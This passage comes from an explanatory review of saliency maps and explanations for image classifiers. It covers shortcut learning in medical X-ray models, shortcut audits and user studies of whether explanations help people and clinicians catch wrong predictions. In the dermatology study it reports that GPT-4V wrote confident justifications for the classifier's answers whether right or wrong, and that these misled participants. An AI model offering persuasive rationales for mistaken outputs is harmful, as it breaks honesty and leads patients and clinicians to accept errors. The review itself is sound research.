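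The classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. Such tests may still miss some shortcuts. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in the second collection too, so a classifier could do well there by relying on position.

Covering a visible marker on an X-ray may leave in place most of the evidence that identifies the hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained a network to identify the hospital system that an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of images from the two largest sources. Maps that showed only the strongest evidence highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. But when the researchers divided the image into a 7 by 7 grid, an average of 35.7 of the 49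 cells were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

They therefore changed the training data instead of the images. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varied how the cases were divided between two hospital systems.

| Pneumonia rates in the two systems | AUC on new images from the same systems | AUC at a third system |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
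| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The unequal pneumonia rates made the network look more accurate on images from the hospitals it was trained on and made it perform worse on images from other hospitals. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital's identity to predict pneumonia, although it doesn't show which signs of the hospital it used.

### Planted faults

The horse and X-ray cases are faults that researchers found. To learn how often maps miss faults, researchers have to plant some and check the maps for them. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto a bamboo forest. The network classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy. Most of the 15 attribution methods they tested gave the background substantial importance, so the maps contained signs of this fault.

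Saliency maps did little to reveal wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the maps of mislabelled images with maps of the same images from a network trained on the correct labels. The maps looked alike, with similarity scores (SSIM) between 0.73 and 0.99. A wrong label changes which class a dog's features count towards, but not where those features are in the image.

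They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. With gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. Most testers said the background classifier's maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some recommended it anyway. The testers rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because they could see its predictions were wrong.

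Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case in which nobody knows which fault to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To check whether a model relied on the tag, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes and counted how many the model then assigned to the tagged class. They called a model faulty if more than 85% of the images switched to that class, and normal if fewer than 10% did.

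The maps separated the two kinds of model far less clearly. These are the SSIM scores for hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged images, against a mask showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, against the same kind of mask | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty model against normal model, on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

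The normal model's maps also resembled the mask, even though adding the tag rarely changed the model's answers. Some of this resemblance may come from SSIM, which rates two mostly dark pictures as similar even if their bright spots differ. But a developer who took a highlighted tag as proof that the model relied on it would risk rejecting a sound model. Adding the tag and counting the changed answers is a better test because it directly measures the tag's effect on the output.

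The last row concerns a developer who has only untagged images. The gradient maps of the faulty and normal models were only weakly similar, so the fault may have affected the maps. However, a developer usually has no normal model for comparison, and the difference between the maps would not show that a tag was the cause. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more optimistic view of detecting unknown shortcuts, but it also compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut.

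In the 2022 paper's second study with people, 200 participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale. Only some participants were warned that the classifier might rely on a shortcut.

| Shown with the predictions | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
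| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with examples. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Saliency maps lowered the model's median rating from 4 to 3, so they seem to have raised some doubt, but a rating of 3 would not stop a company from selling the product. The students in the husky study reached a firmer conclusion, perhaps because they had seen the shortcut cause mistakes and had to say how the classifier worked.

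### Shortcuts that a map cannot show

A saliency map can miss a shortcut that is absent from the image it explains. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in its training images, then examined a misclassified image of a sheep that did not contain the patch. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. Tracing the mistake to the training images that had influenced it most revealed the patch.

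*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports a different result for a white square placed in the top left corner of every training picture of a car. On test images with the square, the brightest point of the map fell on it 96% of the time for gradient maps and 100% for Grad-CAM. On images without the square, the brightest point fell on the empty corner 56% and 92% of the time. If a network has learned to associate the square with cars, an empty corner can count as evidence for "cat". A developer who saw those maps would know that the corner mattered, but would still have to work out what had been there.

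Other shortcuts have no distinct location. The methods in the 2022 tests could not reliably show that a model relied on background blur, even when the researchers knew about it. A map that highlights the background could look the same whether the classifier is using the blur or the trees. A colour tint, like the sepia that LIME misses, has no location. A developer can test for these shortcuts by sharpening the background or removing the tint and seeing whether the classifier's answer changes, but has to suspect the shortcut first.

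People can also overlook a plainly visible feature. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell emergency-department X-rays from ward X-rays without error. They had to go back through the images before they noticed that the emergency department's scanner stored them with black and white reversed.

### Recent audits

Some newer audits compute statistics over a whole dataset instead of searching for odd highlights. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages the saliency within each segment of each image and collects the results in a table. This method revealed shortcuts that affected accuracy so little that ordinary testing could miss them.

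*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method for finding shortcuts that people cannot see, such as signs of a patient's sex in a brain scan. OSCAR compares the model under audit with one trained for the same task on data balanced by sex and one trained to predict sex. For each model, it ranks image regions by their average importance. It then checks whether the audited model's ranking and the sex classifier's ranking differ from the balanced model's in the same way.

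In one experiment, nearly all the training X-rays with fluid around the lungs came from women, and nearly all those without it came from men. The correlation between the two models' departures was at least 0.90 for one type of network and 0.76 for another. The correlation fell towards zero as the researchers added counterexamples to the training data. OSCAR can therefore detect a shortcut that no radiologist would recognise in a heatmap, but someone must first suspect that the classifier relies on sex, have the patients' sex recorded, and train two more models.

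An average over the dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore make the comparison image by image and group the resulting maps, much as SpRAy does. Some groups had higher error rates than others, so an auditor could examine those first. The researchers then tested the maps by changing the models' inputs and internal signals. Suppressing the regions linked to the shortcut and amplifying those linked to the real task generally narrowed the performance gaps between subgroups.

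Hospitals also inspect ordinary heatmaps before they adopt a system. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) made 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps for three chest X-ray classifiers and compared them with boxes that radiologists had drawn around abnormalities. When a classifier named the wrong disease, its map still highlighted real abnormalities more than chance would predict. For example, a classifier might wrongly report a nodule while its map highlights fluid that is there. A reviewer who checks only whether the map highlights something abnormal would approve the wrong diagnosis.

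Conversely, the map highlighted the right area in 51.4% of the findings that one of the classifiers missed, including every missed case of an enlarged heart. Even for correct answers, an average of at most about 15% of the attribution fell inside the boxes. The audit used a single public dataset and left out three important findings, including collapsed lungs, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. Zain and colleagues recommend using such audits alongside a conventional error analysis, in which the false nodule would count as a mistake however sensible its map looked.

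## Whether maps help people predict and check a classifier

The husky study had no comparison group without explanations. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers ran larger experiments, most of which had such a group. They gave participants tasks with a right answer, such as predicting a classifier's output on new inputs, judging whether a given prediction was correct, or making a decision with the model's advice.

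### Predicting the output on new inputs

A person who understands a classifier should be able to predict what it will do with an input they have seen no explanation for. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 64 people with technical backgrounds. They predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photographs. For each new photograph, they could study 12 similar ones and see whether the network had got them right. Half the participants also saw LRP maps of the similar photographs, but never of the new one.

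Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Showing the network's scores made no significant difference. Both groups did worse than a person who always answered "yes", who would have scored 71% because the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs. Across all groups, participants predicted correct detections well (79.4%) but did badly on false alarms (46.9%) and misses (36.7%).

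The maps had a larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network responded to. Features that a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, made up 83.9% of those listed with maps and 54.6% of those listed without. People without maps mentioned the background and colours more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may draw attention away from properties that have no location, such as contrast.

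In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics to predict a classifier's outputs before and after seeing explanations. The test contained as many wrong classifications as right ones, so a student who always guessed the true label would be right only half the time. LIME explanations raised the students' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points for a classifier that predicts income from personal records, but by only 1.0 point for one that classifies film reviews. The 95% confidence interval for the film reviews runs from about −9 to +11 points, so the study was too small to rule out a useful effect.

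In one example, the classifier rated the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Replacing "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" changed the answer to negative. LIME's explanation had included all three original words but gave each a weight below 0.04, so it gave readers no reason to expect that replacing them would reverse the answer. After seeing explanations from LIME or one of the other methods, participants gave only 7 correct responses out of 13.

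*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger experiment on images, with 1,150 participants recruited online and about 30 in each condition. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, predicted its answers for seven new images without any maps, and repeated this twice. One comparison group saw no maps, and another saw conspicuity maps, which contain no information about the classifier.

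The three classifiers distinguished wolves from huskies (by the background), one family of leaves from another, and kit foxes from red foxes. The table gives the average share of the classifiers' answers that participants predicted correctly.

| Shown while studying | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Conspicuity map | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
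| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Gradient times input | 66% | 80% | 57% |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave significant improvements for the wolves and huskies, which supports the original husky result with a proper comparison. For the leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave significant improvements. No method helped with the foxes. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) cites a similar failure for a model that answers questions about images.

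Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. A reader can guess the rule if the map highlights snow, but if it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the reader still doesn't know which ear shape counts for which species. This fits the finding that the highlighted regions of the two classes looked most alike in the fox task. But the three tasks differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

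They also found that a good score on the deletion test did not predict how useful a method would be. Some of the best-scoring methods were among the least useful for the wolves and leaves. Deletion is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, and a faithful map can be hard to read, so this result doesn't mean that unfaithful maps teach people more.

### Judging whether a prediction is correct

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 people a photograph with a network's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. One of the heatmaps came from a program that marks the most prominent object without using the classifier.

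| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday objects and animals (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation (a learned mask) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The heatmaps made no clear difference on ImageNet, and Extremal Perturbation made people significantly worse at judging dog breeds. Two-thirds of the labels in this test were wrong, half of them because the researchers had altered the photographs to fool the network. Nguyen and colleagues therefore estimated the results for unaltered photographs in their usual proportions. In this estimate, people who saw only the network's confidence were right 84.8% of the time on ImageNet, and heatmaps raised this to as much as 88.8%.

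This second result is more favourable, but it is weak evidence that people used what the maps showed about the classifier, because the maps of the most prominent object produced a similar gain. People who saw Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation also tended to accept more labels, which improves accuracy whenever most labels are right.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied the same problem in 19 experiments with 50 online participants each. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones, so the maps did little to help them tell the two apart. The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show that the maps caused participants to believe the predictions.

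In a harder task, participants saw four maps of the same image, each for a different class, and had to pick the correct class without seeing the class names. Guessing would score 25%. With Grad-CAM on birds, participants scored 71.2% when the classifier was right but 26.4% when it was wrong. On ImageNet, they scored 51.2% and 30.0%, respectively.

Kim and colleagues also tested BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches and predicts the class with the highest total. Its heatmaps show exactly the numbers it adds, so they are faithful by design. To identify the predicted class, participants only needed to find the map with the most evidence. They did so for 50.4% of the birds that BagNet classified correctly and 30.0% of those it got wrong. The totals may differ by too little to see, in which case readers can't tell what the model decided even from a faithful map.

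### Deciding with highlighted text

In other experiments, people made the decision themselves with a model's help. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or written to deceive. Each condition had 80 workers, who each judged 20 reviews. A linear classifier was 87% accurate, while workers without help were 51.1% accurate, hardly better than chance.

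Highlighting the ten words with the largest weights, without showing the classifier's answer, helped workers only slightly. Showing the answer without highlights raised their accuracy to roughly 62%, a relative improvement of about 21%. Adding a statement that the classifier was 87% accurate raised it to roughly 75%, a total relative improvement of about 46%. When workers also saw the answer, highlights had about the same effect as that statement.

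The highlights therefore seem to have worked mainly by persuading people to follow the classifier. Alqaraawi and colleagues report that, in the same study, even randomly chosen highlights increased trust, which supports this interpretation. Workers did follow correct answers more often than incorrect ones, but they would have done better by copying every answer.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in several earlier studies explanations had brought people closer to the accuracy of a superior model, but the model alone would have been more accurate than the team. The researchers looked instead for complementary performance, where a person and a model together do better than either alone. To give teams a chance of achieving this, they chose test questions on which the model was about as accurate as people.

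Their 1,626 participants judged reviews of beer or books, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some saw only the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw highlighted words in the reviews, or written reasons for the logic questions. People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing only the answer and confidence. Explanations often made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

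Made-up numbers show how these effects can cancel out. Suppose a model is right on 40 of 50 reviews.

| | Model right (40 reviews) | Model wrong (10 reviews) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | 36 | 5 | 41 |
| With highlights as well | 38 | 3 | 41 |

The total does not show that over-reliance increased, meaning that people followed the model more often when it was wrong. In a smaller pilot study, over-reliance increased less when the program also highlighted words for the opposite answer in another colour. A reader is then less likely to stop at a highlighted compliment and miss the criticism at the end. Bansal and colleagues then tested a version that showed both sides only when the model was unsure, but it did not significantly improve the teams' accuracy.

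### Ratings, performance and metrics in one study

The early experiments usually measured one or two kinds of success each. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared user ratings, user performance and mathematical metrics for the same maps. They recruited 166 graduates in information or communication technology and gave each of them maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME.

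For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with their maps, estimated what percentage of the class the network got right, and predicted whether it would classify six more photographs correctly. At the end they rated their satisfaction and trust.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
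| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (low is good) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (high is good) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of the map inside the object's box | 39% | 44% | 41% |

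Users' satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between the methods, even though Grad-CAM users estimated accuracy significantly better than the other two groups and made significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME users. Guided backpropagation had the best values on four of the seven metrics, including deletion, so the best method depends on the measure.

The differences in performance are small and may partly come from how the maps were presented. Grad-CAM's highlights lay over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's over a faint one, and guided backpropagation's over none, although all participants could see the original above the map. The study also had no group without maps, so it can rank the three methods but cannot show that any of them helped.

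Kares and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation may suit safety-critical work, where faithfulness matters most. That advice looks risky, because the method's maps can stay almost the same after researchers replace a network's weights with random numbers.

They also checked whether estimates of accuracy were better when maps had better metrics. For guided backpropagation and LIME, estimates were better when deletion scores were better. But for LIME, estimates were worse when insertion scores were better, and for both Grad-CAM and LIME, they were better when maps changed more under small disturbances. These results rest on only 12 classes, and the analysis did not account for some classes being easier to judge than others, so the unexpected associations may reflect the classes more than the maps.

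### Why satisfaction is a poor guide

Satisfaction, understanding and performance depend on different things. A person can be satisfied with a map because it looks sensible, without finding out whether they have read it correctly. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiments rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and at 3.5 after seeing their scores. Hase and Bansal asked students how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, and found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions.

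To understand a classifier, the reader has to work out a rule from several examples and apply it to an image in which the animal stands differently or is half hidden. The participants who saw LRP maps could name more parts of the animal, but still struggled to predict the network's mistakes.

How well people decide also depends on their knowledge of the subject and the model's accuracy. Someone who has learned that a network identifies dogs by their ears may still not know which breed has such ears. But the workers who judged hotel reviews improved by following an accurate classifier, which they could do without understanding it.

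### Checking the answer

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that these results are mixed because an explanation improves a joint decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the model's answer with less effort than solving the problem. Their main example is a maze. If a program reports only that the maze has a way out, a person can either believe it or search for themselves. If the program also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall.

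A simple calculation shows what such a check is worth. Suppose solving a problem takes s seconds, checking an answer takes c seconds, and the model is right with probability p. A person who checks first, and solves the problem only if the check fails, needs on average

c + (1 − p) × s seconds

This is less than s whenever c is less than p × s. Even an inaccurate model can then be useful. In an example from Fok and Weld, a person who is 80% accurate works with a model that is 10% accurate. The person can always tell when the model is right, so together they reach an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

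Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the model's answer. In all five cases where it did, the person and model together did better than either alone. In the other 24, they did so only three times, and in those three, people did just as well without the explanations. None of the five verifiable explanations was a map of feature importance. Four were written reasons and one showed paths through a maze. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known. Classifying them before running the experiment would be a stronger test.

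The argument fits highlighted text well. Fok and Weld give the example of a model that answers "Ulm" when asked where Albert Einstein was born, and highlights the sentence in an encyclopedia article that says so. If the article takes 40 seconds to read, the sentence takes 5, and the model is right 80% of the time, then reading the sentence first, and the article only when the answer is wrong, takes 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 13 seconds on average. The reader must trust the article, but the highlight can support a good decision even if it is unfaithful, meaning that the model didn't use that sentence to reach its answer.

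The same kind of highlight fails for a film review that opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. If the model classifies the review as positive and the highlight covers the praise, the highlighted words support that classification, and the reader has to read the rest of the review to find the mistake. Even a highlight that faithfully shows what the model used saves no effort here, because the reader would have to do the same reading without it.

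A heatmap over the right object with the wrong label has the same weakness. Nguyen and colleagues altered photographs to fool the network, which labeled one of a bird called a bee-eater "lorikeet". A heatmap on the bird shows that the network used the bird and not the branch, but it doesn't help the user identify the bird. Rejecting the label requires knowing what a lorikeet looks like, and a user who knows that can reject it without the map.

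Three training photographs of lorikeets are more useful, because they show a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks. This may be why similar images helped people on ImageNet. Similar images lowered accuracy in the main test on dog breeds, where they often showed a breed almost identical to the right one and most participants could not tell the two apart. Fok and Weld class similar images as not allowing verification, but they also describe verification as a matter of degree. How far users can check an answer against similar images evidently depends on what they can recognise.

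A heatmap in the wrong place is more useful, because a highlight on the background gives the user a reason to be suspicious. However, the label may still be right, as when a classifier correctly labels an animal a wolf because of the snow. A user who rejects every such label will reject some correct ones, and will still have to identify the animal without help.

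## Whether maps help clinicians and patients catch a wrong diagnosis

Most participants in the earlier experiments lacked the knowledge to correct a classifier's label. A doctor who sees a heatmap over the wrong part of a scan might be able to reject the diagnosis and supply the right one. To find out whether doctors do this, a study has to report results separately for cases where the AI is wrong, when a useful map reduces over-reliance, and cases where the AI is right, when the map reduces under-reliance. A single accuracy figure combines the two kinds of case and also depends on how often the AI was wrong in that study.

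### Lay people judging moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues tested 623 people without medical training and 153 primary care physicians. The lay participants looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without advice from a classifier, which classified ten correctly and two incorrectly.

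Participants were randomly assigned to four groups, all of which saw the classifier's answer and its confidence. One group also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, another saw three similar images with the same label, and a third saw a written explanation. GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, wrote these written explanations. It was given the classifier's answer but had no access to how the classifier had reached it, and it gave reasons for the answer whether or not the answer was correct.

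| Shown to lay people | Change in accuracy, all cases | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +4.8 points | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With Grad-CAM | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Showing a Grad-CAM heatmap with the AI's answer added 0.7 points to the benefit of showing the answer alone (95% confidence interval −3.0 to +4.4). The heatmap did not help people catch wrong answers either. When the AI was wrong, the loss was slightly larger with the heatmap than without it, though this difference was also far from significant. Written explanations had the clearest effect, making people follow the classifier more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

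The overall gains depend on how often the classifier was right, which was for ten of the 12 photographs. With Grad-CAM, people gained an average of 9.5 points on those ten and lost an average of 15.3 on the other two. That works out to a gain of about 5.4 points per photograph, close to the reported 5.5. If the classifier had been wrong about six of the 12 and people had followed it just as readily, they would have lost about 2.9 points per photograph.

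Wrong advice also lowered accuracy more than right advice raised it, as Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, points out in an interview with Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. This is partly because people were right about 70% of the time without help, so good advice could correct at most 30 answers in 100, while bad advice could spoil up to 70. Grad-CAM users showed about 31% of the possible gain and 22% of the possible loss, compared with 28% and 21% for people who saw only the classifier's answer. These percentages assume that people started out equally accurate on the photographs the classifier got right and those it got wrong, which may not hold if the images that fool a classifier also fool people.

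The advice mostly helped people avoid false alarms. Across the four groups, accuracy rose by 11.1 points on photographs of harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, which was not a significant change.

A plausible written explanation can mislead. In one case the classifier called an unusual but benign mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V justified this by pointing out that the two halves of the mole did not match. Participants had just learned in a tutorial that asymmetry is a warning sign, so the explanation gave them a reason to accept the mistake. Xu and colleagues note that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

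### Primary care physicians

The physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of a wide range of skin diseases. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and one of their three was right 16.1% of the time. The classifier was right in about 79% of the cases they saw.

| Shown to physicians | Gain in accuracy of first diagnosis | Gain when any of three counts |
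|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +25.8 points | +45.0 |
| With Grad-CAM | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| With similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| With a written explanation | +17.7 | +36.9 |

In the study, neither Grad-CAM nor the other explanations clearly improved on giving clinicians the answer alone. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the answer alone, which is true of the first diagnosis, but none of the explanations differed significantly from it on that measure. When any of the three diagnoses counted, clinicians scored highest with Grad-CAM.

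Physicians' confidence rose by a significant 2.8 points with the Grad-CAM heatmap and by a non-significant 1.8 points with the answer alone. The two increases are so close that the heatmap may not explain the difference.

When the classifier was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the bad advice because they check a suggestion against a diagnosis they already have in mind. This may be right, but accuracy is a poor measure of resistance when most initial diagnoses are wrong. If physicians start with 12 correct diagnoses in 100, following every wrong suggestion can lower their accuracy by at most 12 percentage points. In the other 88 cases, a physician can follow the AI from one wrong diagnosis to another, and accuracy stays the same.

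Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students and found that they relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This suggests that expertise affects how much people rely on the AI, but it doesn't show how often the physicians followed wrong advice. A direct test would count how often they changed their diagnosis to the classifier's wrong one.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

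Half of Xu and colleagues' participants diagnosed each photograph before they saw the advice. The other half saw the advice right away, then reconsidered with it hidden. By the end, the two halves were about equally accurate. The differences, 0.5 points for lay people and 2.0 for physicians, were not significant.

The researchers still recommend that users commit to a diagnosis before seeing the classifier's advice. They base this on the share of participants who were wrong on every case the classifier got wrong, whom they call deferential. Showing the advice first raised this share by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people, which was not significant, and by 19.0 points among physicians who saw written explanations.

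This measure picks up poor skill as well as deference. Someone who ignored the classifier and was right 60% of the time would have a 16% chance of misjudging both of the cases it got wrong, and so of being counted as deferential. For someone who was right 80% of the time, the chance is 4%. The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential lay people were less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the rest), because less accurate participants are more likely to be labelled deferential even if they never follow the AI.

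A mammography study suggests that giving their own reading first offers radiologists limited protection against wrong advice. When they saw the wrong advice before deciding, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they had already given a correct reading, they changed it to match the wrong advice in 33.9% of cases.

### Heatmaps on mammograms

Those figures come from *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, *European Radiology*, 2026), which reports the strongest result in favour of heatmaps. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms first without help, then with an AI's advice, and finally with the advice and a Grad-CAM heatmap, with at least a month between sessions.

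The AI rated each mammogram on a scale like BI-RADS, which radiologists use to grade how suspicious a breast image is. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers moved 30% of the ratings up or down by one category. A shift of one category can change a patient's care. For example, BI-RADS category 3 usually leads to a follow-up scan and category 4 to a biopsy.

| Radiologists followed the altered advice | Advice only | With heatmap |
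|---|---|---|
| Advice shown before their own reading | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Advice shown after their own reading | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The two least experienced radiologists improved most. When they saw the advice first, they followed altered ratings 41.7% of the time without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. On mammograms with unaltered advice, the group's accuracy was 86.2% without help and 90.1% with the advice and heatmap, but the advice alone may have produced that gain.

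Over-reliance halved, which is a large effect, but other explanations are possible because the heatmap session always came last. By then, each radiologist had read the same mammograms twice and had worked through a session in which almost a third of the ratings were wrong. They may have learned to distrust the AI or remembered some of the harder cases. These effects would have balanced out if half the radiologists had used the heatmaps before the plain advice.

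The sample is also small. The 180 readings in each cell come from only six people, so one person behaving differently could change the result considerably. The researchers' adjusted analysis gives a weaker effect than the raw counts. When the altered advice came first, the odds of following it with heatmaps were 0.56 times the odds without them in the adjusted analysis, compared with 0.38 times using the counts in the table.

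Another problem is that the researchers created the errors by changing the AI's ratings afterwards. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* does not specify whether they computed new heatmaps to match. If the heatmaps still explained the original ratings, they could contradict the altered ones, for instance by highlighting a suspicious mass in an image rated probably benign. A radiologist could use that conflict to spot the error, but a real mistake might not produce one, because the rating and the heatmap would both come from the same faulty calculation.

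Even a new heatmap for the altered rating would not fully solve this problem. The researchers altered ratings on mammograms that the AI may have handled correctly, so the right answer may have been fairly easy to see. Real errors tend to occur on difficult images. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the researchers present the study as a controlled demonstration that bias can be reduced, not as an estimate of how often it occurs in screening.

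Over-reliance can be much higher than in this study when AI advice comes without explanations. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with advice from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Readers may find it harder to doubt an AI that starts with a perfect record than one that makes errors throughout.

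A heatmap may be least useful when the AI misses a cancer altogether. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. A map that did not highlight the tumour could draw their attention further away from it. But the maps in Zain and colleagues' audit often highlighted findings that the classifier had missed, so some maps could help a reader notice them.

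### Doctors who reject correct advice

Doctors can also lose accuracy by ignoring an AI that is right. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) tested 125 participants, who looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions, without AI, with its advice, and with both the advice and annotations on the scan. The order was random, which removes the main weakness of the mammography study.

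*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 trainees or physicians from other fields. The AI was right in 80% of cases. Relying on the AI too little reduced performance more than relying on it too much, and doctors tended to reject correct advice when they were uncertain.

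The AI's 80% accuracy partly explains this result. On 50 scans, its advice would be correct for 40 and wrong for ten. A doctor who rejected 15% of the correct advice and followed 40% of the wrong advice would make six errors from under-reliance and four from over-reliance, despite handling the wrong advice far worse. With a less accurate AI, over-reliance could cause more errors than under-reliance.

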